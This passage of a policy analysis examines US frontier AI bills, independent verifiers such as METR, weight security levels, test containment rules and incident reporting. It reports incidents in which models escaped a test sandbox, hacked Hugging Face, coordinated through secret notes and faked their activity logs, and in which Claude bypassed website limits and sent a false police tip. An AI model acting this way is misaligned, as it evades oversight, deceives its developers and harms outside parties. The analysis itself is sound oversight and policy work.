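An IVO must apply the standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

Taken literally, this is an expected-value calculation. Suppose a model will bring $40 billion in benefits, and the catastrophe would kill a million people. At $10 million a life, roughly what federal agencies use in cost-benefit analyses, the loss would be $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.4%, because 0.4% of $10 trillion is $40 billion. If the IVO estimates that chance at between 0.01% and 1%, the expected loss is between $1 billion and $100 billion, so the model passes at the low end of the range and fails at the high end.

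An honest estimate of loss-of-control risk could easily span a wide range. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" this risk, which nobody has a settled method of measuring. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks.

An independent verification organization (IVO) would have to judge documents like Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report's case on misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". An assessor can examine the evidence for that claim but can't use it to calculate expected deaths, because "very unlikely" isn't a numerical probability.

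The benefits are no easier to estimate. An IVO would have to decide whether to count all $40 billion or only what the model adds to a rival's product that is nearly as good. It would also have to forecast sales, scientific discoveries and lost jobs, which red teams know little about. Anthropic's report has a section on benefits, but the bill's test concerns a particular model, and the section's title, as listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, refers to the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier company.

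The test also allows more danger as models become more valuable. If the model in the example were worth $400 billion, it could have a 4% chance of killing a million people and still pass. Few of those people would have agreed to the risk, and many might never have used the model.

Some weighing of benefits against risks is unavoidable, since a rule that allowed no risk would ban every frontier model, including ones that help develop vaccines or defend hospital networks. Drug regulators routinely weigh the two, but they have trials that measure both in the same patients. Congress could ask IVOs only to estimate the risk and test the safeguards, and leave the weighing to an official who answers to elected politicians. It could also set a maximum risk that no benefit could justify exceeding, though somebody would still have to estimate whether a model was under it.

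### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has already tried something like verification. It published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in May, October and November 2026.

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.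 Examples in the internal version that were missing from the public one also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

A small team with one long document could therefore reach a conclusion, and for different reasons from the company's. The reasons matter to a regulator because a finding of safety that depends on a model's limited ability may not hold for the next model. The reviewers could not establish that the models were well aligned. Better access might have reduced their doubt, but would not have removed it if Cotra is right about the state of the science.

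In May, METR (2026) had caught a simpler fault in Anthropic's February report. The report drew on an internal survey about how staff used Anthropic's models, and its summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to show much about overall risk. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low if it had only the report's evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

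METR had much more access by November, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

That access also revealed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was not false, so an auditor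 who checked only for false statements would probably have passed it.

Readers had to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

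The FRONTIER Act would only partly improve on this. Commerce could read the full assessment, and federal and state officials could challenge a redaction as too broad, with a ruling due in 30 days. But the bill permits redactions to protect trade secrets, which would cover much of what Anthropic removed, and it does not specify what happens if the Under Secretary finds a redaction too broad.

### Who picks the checker

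Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have no such veto over an IVO, because each assessment goes directly to Commerce. But the bill doesn't stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft first, and the developer, as the IVO's client, could press hard for changes.

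Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced that it was working more closely with outside evaluators. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access much like an employee's, and the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. A Japanese news article by Akinai (2026) reports that the METR team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic's definition of independence excludes evaluators that hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally.

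Accountants would probably find that definition too narrow. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself by that standard. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

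The last objection is the strongest against a voluntary arrangement, and a statute could address it. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers that the bank can't withdraw. The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO a right of access and impose fines on developers that refused it. Social ties are harder to legislate against, because the people who understand frontier models best have often worked with the people who build them. A strict rule against such ties might leave a regulator with assessors who are independent but miss problems.

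The bill's firmest financial rules apply to the yearly auditor. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's results. IVOs have the more sensitive job, but the bill leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations. It requires an IVO to be independent of the AI industry, though the industry would presumably pay most of the IVO's fees.

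A flat fee does not remove the pressure on an IVO to please the developer. If three IVOs shared five very large developers, losing one client could cost an IVO half its income. The bill doesn't bar a developer from replacing an IVO after a harsh assessment, or require it to explain why it did. Congress could set fixed terms and allow early dismissal only with Commerce's approval. It could also have Commerce assign the IVOs and pay them from a charge on developers. Assignment would stop developers from shopping for an IVO, but it would give more influence to an official whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. A White House that wanted a favorable assessment could press that official to assign a lenient IVO.

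The threat of losing a license has the opposite effect. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had reported the problem, had recommended adequate fixes, and could show that the developer had failed to make them. A cautious IVO would therefore report every doubt it had. That is better than reporting none, but serious problems could be overlooked among minor ones. Revocation would also be hard to carry out with only two or three IVOs in business, since the clients of the one that lost its license would have few alternatives.

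The White House Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A company might hire the firm that helped design the controls under review. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the assessors' own work, all of which have precedents in financial auditing.

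Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses, and would gain from rules that favored accredited assessors. The article's criticism of the Accord is still correct, because the definitions are missing from the text. Its call for accreditation deserves more caution. A requirement modeled on accounting could shut out small technical groups like METR while admitting large firms that have never tested a frontier model.

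| Check | What it judges | How often | Independence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Every year | No financial interest either way; no pay that depends on results |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Whether the safeguards are good enough | At least every six months | Independent of the AI industry; details left to regulations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer complied with the act's rules on frameworks and reports | Every year from 2028 | No financial interest in the developer |
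| White House Accord | Whether the company's controls work | Not specified | "Independent", without a definition |

### A small market and a tempting target

Few organizations could do an IVO's job today. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to test governance and evidence. Neither background, in Desai's view, is enough for the whole task. The FRONTIER Act would allow partnerships in which, for example, an accounting firm held the license and subcontracted the technical tests to specialists, as long as the firm stayed responsible for the result. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and whether they are really independent.

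Deep access also makes auditors worth attacking. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

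The bill lets developers impose security rules on a yearly auditor to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but on an IVO only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The shorter list for IVOs is probably an oversight, because an IVO is more likely than a yearly auditor to handle test results about weapons.

### Near-total immunity for licensed organizations

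If an IVO carelessly approved weak safeguards and a catastrophe followed, the FRONTIER Act would bar almost every lawsuit against the IVO over the losses, under both federal and state law, as long as it was licensed when it made the assessment. The developer's liability is a separate matter.

The one exception covers death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through "willful misconduct". The bill borrows its definition of that term from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A victim would have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. The victim could not demand internal documents until the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. The claim would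 fail as a matter of law if the IVO had acted consistently with its statutory duties and the Under Secretary's guidance.

A company that lost $2 billion in property would have no claim, even if the IVO had lied. The bill forbids an IVO to misrepresent anything material in its reports but sets no fine for doing so. The likely penalties are loss of its license and prosecution under the general law against false statements to the government.

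The first argument for a liability shield is the size of the possible losses. A property loss counts as catastrophic only if it exceeds $1 billion. If an IVO earned $20 million a year from a developer, one judgment of that size would equal 50 years of fees. Insurers might refuse to cover that risk, and then only a reckless firm, or one with nothing to lose, would apply for a license. Fear of lawsuits could also lead IVOs to qualify their reports so heavily that nobody could act on them. Another argument for a shield is that the developer, not the IVO, builds the model and decides whether to release it.

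These are good arguments for limiting liability, but they don't justify protecting an IVO when its gross carelessness or deliberate lies lead to the destruction of property. The developer chooses the IVO and can replace it, which gives the IVO a commercial reason to be lenient. The risk of being sued by people its leniency might hurt would discourage this, but the bill removes nearly all of that risk. The IVO could still lose its license, but that depends on an Under Secretary who approved its methods and may not want to admit a mistake.

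The immunity also protects IVOs only against claims for the worst harms, because it covers only losses from a catastrophic risk. Victims could presumably still sue an IVO under ordinary state law if its carelessness contributed to 40 deaths, but they could not sue if it contributed to 400. The yearly auditor, whose judgments are narrower and easier to get right, has no immunity in either case.

A drafter could keep IVOs insurable by capping an IVO's damages, perhaps at ten times its yearly fee from the developer, and requiring the IVO to carry insurance up to the cap. In the example, the IVO would risk $200 million instead of $1 billion or more, and its insurer would have a reason to examine its work before a catastrophe. The cap could exclude gross negligence and fraud. Victims of a large disaster would still recover only a fraction of their losses from the IVO, so capped liability would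 do more to encourage careful assessment than to compensate them.

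## How to require security for model weights and test systems

Every auditor, tester or agency with deep access to a model gives thieves one more place to steal it from. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many safeguards are in the weights themselves. A thief could therefore remove them, and the public would then learn little about the stolen copy from the red teaming and auditing done under a federal standard.

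### What to protect, and from whom

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs, and each copy of the weights is a separate theft risk. According to *Security*, a FAR.AI talk on data centers, researchers at AI laboratories sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common.

The methods used to build a model are also a target for theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the nonprofit research organization RAND, explains that they are harder to contain than the model's weights because the know-how is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rival who learned the methods would still have to pay for a training run, but would get a better model for the same money.

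Criminals may want to sell the weights or demand a ransom. An insider already has a password and a reason to be in the building. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, a grand jury indicted a man on charges that he took AI trade secrets from Google while secretly working for two Chinese companies. A foreign state can recruit insiders, write its own hacking tools and tamper with equipment before delivery.

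Developers also have to guard against the model itself. A model running on the company's computers might copy its own weights to an outside server or break into someone else's systems. A rule about theft of weights would not cover the break-in.

### RAND's five security levels

Most people who discuss weight security use a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with more than 30 security and AI experts. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. They defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers a system should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

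| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access controls, ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, encryption, logs of sensitive use, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, software that makes copying hard, an insider threat program, two independent layers of security |
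| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL4 is meant to protect against attackers who can run more than 100 operations a year, and SL5 against the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so.

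The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3's measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND describes its lists as information for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. A statute that simply required "SL3" would turn that advice into law before anyone had settled how to check compliance.

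### How the main measures work

At SL3, a developer keeps the weights in a few closely managed places. Staff use the model through software that runs it without giving them the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought reducing access that far was unnecessary or impossible.

Frontier models' weights take up terabytes, so a thief needs time as well as access. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the hardware lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the room that holds them, stealing a full copy would take 200 days. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, would still need 50 days and would have to go unnoticed throughout.

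But a limit on outgoing data also restricts a popular model's ordinary answers. At about four bytes of text per token, 10 gigabytes is 2.5 billion tokens, and a service with hundreds of millions of users could easily need more than that each day. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits very useful and nearly harmless, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. They may have had different systems in mind, because a limit suits a training cluster much better than a public service.

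*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes the strictest version of these limits. It is a first draft by a task force that includes security staff from the leading laboratories. The weights would stay in "enclaves", each in a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Only code that staff have tested and signed could run there. People would carry encrypted drives between enclaves for large transfers. The task force concedes that this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centers, and it is asking for better ideas.

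Confidential computing protects weights while a model is running. The weights stay encrypted in memory, and the processor decrypts them only inside a protected area, so an intruder who controls the server still can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly regarded it as the next step. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for part of the protection, and commercial products are not designed to stop someone who can physically tamper with the chip. New security features take chipmakers years to develop, so if a law required full protection next year, no product on the market would meet the requirement.

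The draft sets five tiers of vetting for staff. Vetting for the top tiers includes interviews with staff and their references, and the company closely monitors what these staff do on sensitive systems. Two people must authorize critical operations on the weights. The draft expresses doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a determined foreign state, and raises the possibility of new legal authority for government help. Congress could provide that authority by letting developers request official background checks for a limited number of posts.

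### Where the laboratories stand, and what improvement costs

The laboratories do not publish their RAND security levels, so outsiders can only estimate them. In *Security*, the speaker estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to attacks by foreign states.

An incident in April 2026 suggests SL3 may be generous. On the day Anthropic gave selected partners its restricted Mythos Preview model, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach it. The group could use the model, which is less serious than copying its weights. Tom's Hardware traces the breach to Mercor, which handles data for AI companies, and then to LiteLLM, a Mercor supplier. LiteLLM had allegedly relied on fake security credentials from another firm, Delve. RAND's SL3 requires a developer's suppliers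 to be as secure as the developer. If the allegation is true, someone in this chain accepted a certificate without checking the security it was supposed to certify.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some idea of what improving security costs. In the spring, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had finished by early summer. If each engineer costs $600,000 a year, three months of their time costs about $22 million. That is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, though the delayed products may have cost more.

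SL5 would cost far more, because it requires shielded buildings and new chips, which a developer can't add at short notice. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding they need it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who helped write the 2024 RAND report, proposes a national program to reach SL5.

A company that paid for all this alone could fall behind. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* favors SL3 for now and argues that even a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 by itself, partly because of pressure from less careful rivals. That pressure is probably the best argument for a legal minimum, since a company can slow its research for the sake of security without losing ground if its competitors have to do the same.

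### Keeping a model inside its test

The tests in a federal standard would also carry risk, since testers often remove a model's safeguards and tell it to break into computer systems. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models got into real ones during such tests. The tests used another organization's environment, which a configuration mistake had left connected to the internet. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

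Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defense, the setup of the test environment. Sealing the environment correctly might not have been enough either, since OpenAI's models had escaped a sealed test by exploiting an unknown software flaw. Anthropic now asks outside organizations that run cyber tests on its unreleased models to follow these rules:

- Block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model's own interface, and check the setup before every evaluation.
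- Have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment.
- Confirm that the task is solvable, because a model that gets stuck may look for a way around it.
- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of describing a setup that may turn out to be different.
- Monitor the model in real time and stop any run that goes outside the limits.

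A regulator could adopt most of this list unchanged, and it requires no new buildings or chips. But the list covers only cyber tests, and on October 9 Anthropic disclosed problems in a wider range of work. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that the affected organizations included government agencies and that the White House responded by directing AI firms to secure their systems. Fortune reported that in one case a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

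Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations. A statute should also restrict web access for all internal evaluations, because even an ordinary test of form-filling can send false information to the police. Congress would need an exception for tests that can't work without the live internet, and for those it could require the developer to list the permitted sites and have a person ready to stop the run.

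### What the laws and bills require

The weight security clause in the three state laws covers "unreleased" weights. A similar clause in the July FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, covers "nonpublic" weights. "Nonpublic" is the better word because it still applies when a company releases a model by selling access to it but keeps the weights private. A developer in that position might argue that California's clause no longer applies to its model.

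| | What the developer must secure | How well | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Unreleased weights | Developer decides and describes | Included |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Nonpublic weights | Developer decides and describes, subject to Commerce's rules | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's framework | Weights, training and operating systems, partners' access, internal development processes | In proportion to the harm a breach could do | Included |

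The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness on security as on red teaming. Commerce would set minimum requirements, but a developer could argue that they apply only to its description of its security, not to the security itself. Congress could settle this by stating that a developer "shall protect" its weights to the level Commerce sets.

The duty would also apply only to large developers. Birch, the invented laboratory with almost no revenue, would not have to describe its security, although its weights could be as useful to a thief as anyone's. For weight security, a drafter should drop the revenue test and base the duty only on what the model can do.

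Anthropic's June framework covers much more. It would require developers to test their own defenses regularly, including against insiders, and to tell the agency what kinds of problems they found and whether they had fixed them. Outside evaluators with access to powerful or unprotected versions of a model would need correspondingly strong security. Developers would also get a channel for reporting "distillation", in which someone uses a model's answers to train a rival without accessing the original's weights.

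The framework does not set a security level, though, and it predates the July incidents. It requires evaluators to protect the models in their care but does not require them to keep a model off the internet. A bill based on the framework should add the August testing rules.

### Two October incidents outside the weight rules

In October, a security startup called Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents exploited flaws in administrative and sales software made by other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (Crónica Viva, 2026), which cites The Washington Post.

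Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it had not exposed weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. The company had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and blocked the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security.

Anthropic's separation of its business systems from its models appears to have worked. But the incident is weaker evidence that the weights would be safe from a real thief, who would not report the flaws and could spend months using what the first break-in revealed. Salary records and private messages, for example, could help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to bribe. A clause about weights would not apply to the business systems, and Anthropic's own framework, which covers the "development environment", might not either.

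In the other incident, which required no hacking, OpenAI found a recording device on September 30 behind a conference room television, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on October 9. According to the criminal complaint, cameras had recorded him about six times near the room, which he had no authority to use. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

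If the charge is true, the target was what people said in that room, and technical protection of the weights would not have prevented the spying. Insider-threat programs and searches for hidden devices address this kind of spying, and RAND includes both at SL3. A statute that covers only weights would let the developer decide whether to adopt these measures.

### Pentagon rules, NIST overlays and a GAO audit

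The closest thing to a federal security standard for AI is in military contracting. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The framework must address insider and supplier risks, tampering and theft, and build on the security rules that contractors already follow. Contractors have no new obligations until the Pentagon adds the framework to its contracting rules.

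Even then, a developer could keep its most capable model for internal research, sell the military an older one, and argue that the requirements apply only to the older one. Congress was still working on the fiscal 2027 defense bill in early December. It could use that bill to extend the framework to every frontier model a contractor holds, whether or not the Pentagon buys it.

NIST has a large catalog of security controls, which federal agencies must use. An "overlay" adapts the catalog to a particular kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, including one for developers and others for organizations that use AI agents. These are guidance, so private developers can ignore them. Thiergart and colleagues also wrote their draft as an overlay on the NIST catalog, partly because high-security organizations already know it. A statute could therefore direct NIST to finish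 an overlay for frontier developers and then make it binding, which would be quicker than inventing a separate system.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act took a gentler approach. It would have had the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit the measures that protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The audit would give Congress better evidence than the current guesses about SL2 and SL3. But the GAO mostly examines federal agencies, so the statute would need to give it access to developers' systems. Someone else would also have to act on the results, because the GAO cannot order a company to fix anything.

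### A fixed minimum or a duty of reasonable security

Congress could require particular measures, or it could require "reasonable" security and let courts and regulators decide what that means. Suppose 400 employees at a developer can read the weights, and a criminal group copies them with one employee's stolen password. Under a reasonableness rule, the outcome of the case would depend on whether 400 was too many. RAND's experts disagreed on that question, so each side could find a credible expert to testify. If a rule had capped access at 50 people, an inspector could have found the violation before the theft.

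A vague duty can also be hard to enforce. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required a reasonable security program without specifying what the company had to do.

The argument against fixed measures is that they go out of date and draw attention away from anything not on the list. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework can do this, and that an overly flexible one can leave a company insecure even though it followed the instructions. Attackers are also improving. Cathedral's agents needed less than a day, and defenses that would have stopped most criminals in 2024 may not stop criminals using similar agents.

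Congress could combine a general duty with specific requirements by following the RAND scale, which defines each security level by the attacker and then lists measures. It could require developers to protect every frontier model against criminals and insiders, and to protect models that pass a set threshold of dangerous ability against leading state hackers. Commerce would publish the measures it considers sufficient and update them every year. A developer could use a different method if it showed that the method worked as well. Financial regulation already has a rule like this, with a general duty to protect customers' data and specific requirements such as encryption.

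To check compliance, an outside team could try to steal a decoy file as large as the real weights. As with red teaming, a successful attack would prove more than a failed one, because a foreign state has more time and money than any test team. The SL5 draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Such an attacker might steal the weights even from a developer that had met the standard, so Congress should not treat every theft as a violation. If reporting the loss meant a fine, that developer would have a strong motive to keep quiet.

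For now, SL3 is a sensible legal minimum. SL5 is too high because nobody knows how to achieve it. SL4 is harder to judge. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow down research, some of which is safety work. People who study a model's internal workings need direct access to the weights, and so do some outside evaluators. If a cap on access excluded them, fewer people would understand the model being protected. Congress could set a deadline for SL4 two or three years ahead and have developers reserve suitable buildings and order suitable chips in the meantime.

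The government should meet the same minimum. If the Energy Department kept the weights it received under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on a weaker system than the developers' own, the bill would make theft easier.

### Secrecy and open weights

A detailed public account of a developer's defenses would help attackers, but a vague one would not let outsiders judge whether the defenses are adequate. Anthropic proposes that developers publish a general description and give the agency the details on request. The public could also learn which security level a developer had to meet, when an outsider last tested its defenses, and whether serious problems remained unfixed after a set period. This information would not help a thief decide where to attack. The agency's own files would be very useful to a thief, so inspectors might do better to read the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices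 and leave them there.

RAND leaves out open-weight models, because guarding one copy is pointless once anyone can download another. A statute should still protect the weights until the developer publishes them. If someone stole them before then, the developer would lose the choice of whether to publish, possibly before testers had finished.

If published weights are exempt from the security rules, a mid-sized developer facing an expensive SL4 requirement could escape it by posting its weights online, giving every attacker the weights the rule was meant to protect. Congress could prevent this by requiring the developer to complete its dangerous-capability tests and publish the results before it releases the weights.

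Tampering would still matter after release, because an intruder who altered the file just before publication could plant hidden behavior in every downloaded copy. A developer can reduce that risk cheaply by publishing a digital fingerprint of the tested file, which lets anyone check that their copy matches it.

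## Incident reports and emergency orders to stop a model

Tests and security measures will sometimes fail, so a federal standard has to specify what a developer must report after a failure, how soon, and who can order the developer to stop using or selling the model.

### Deadlines and definitions

California gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours once their laws take effect. The July FRONTIER Act would also allow 72 hours, and reports would go to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. All four require developers to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

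The reporting period also starts at different points. Under the New York State Senate's text and the federal bill, it starts once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In California it starts at discovery, which a developer might try to postpone by not reaching a formal conclusion.

The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), covers four kinds of incident:

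1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

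New York uses the same list, and Illinois follows it closely. The FRONTIER Act removes the requirement of death or injury from the first and third items. If a foreign spy agency copied a model's weights without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report the theft under the federal bill but probably not under any of the state laws. For a standard meant to protect national security, this may be the most important difference.

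In June, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which deals only with reporting. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about incidents such as a model trying to evade human oversight or someone gaining unauthorized access to weights, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). The department would then have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious threats. Moran thinks a short bill could pass sooner than a broad package, which is plausible because much of the fight over the larger bills is about state law.

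### The escape from OpenAI's test

In early summer 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Tom's Hardware identifies the test as ExploitGym, a set of roughly 900 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known software bug into a working attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The company kept the models on an isolated network whose only link to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages.

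The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, so they broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents (running copies of the models) found a message board where they could leave one another secret notes, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials from a security monitoring tool.

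The break-in at Hugging Face took place over the weekend of July 11. The company stopped it and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI identified them on July 21 as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released on July 9, and a more capable internal model.

### Whether anyone had to report it

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act require reports only about frontier models. Sol, a leading commercial product, probably qualifies. The internal model was mainly responsible for the breach, but public data do not show whether it qualifies. If either model does, the four kinds of incident apply as follows.

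The published accounts describe stolen credentials and code but no stolen weights, so the first does not apply. The second does not apply either, because nobody died and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense of the words, but the state laws did not require a report on that ground because nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act would have required one, though OpenAI could have objected that the bill does not define "loss of control" and that the company could have switched the agents off once it noticed them. Congress could prevent that argument by stating that an escape from a test environment counts as loss of control.

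Deception is the hardest of the four to judge. California's law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply, although KQED reads it as covering this kind of evaluation. The remaining question is whether the agents' behavior demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. There is a reasonable case that it did, because hundreds of agents attacked another company together and some of the evidence they left for their own developer was false.

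California's officials disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their findings in late August, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

The deadlines in this table count from July 21, when OpenAI certainly knew of the incident, but they may have started running earlier. None of the incident's known facts would have triggered the 24-hour rule.

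| Rule | Was a report due? | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The state says no; arguable because of the deception | Office of Emergency Services | August 5 |
| New York, if in force | Same argument | New office in the Department of Financial Services | July 24 |
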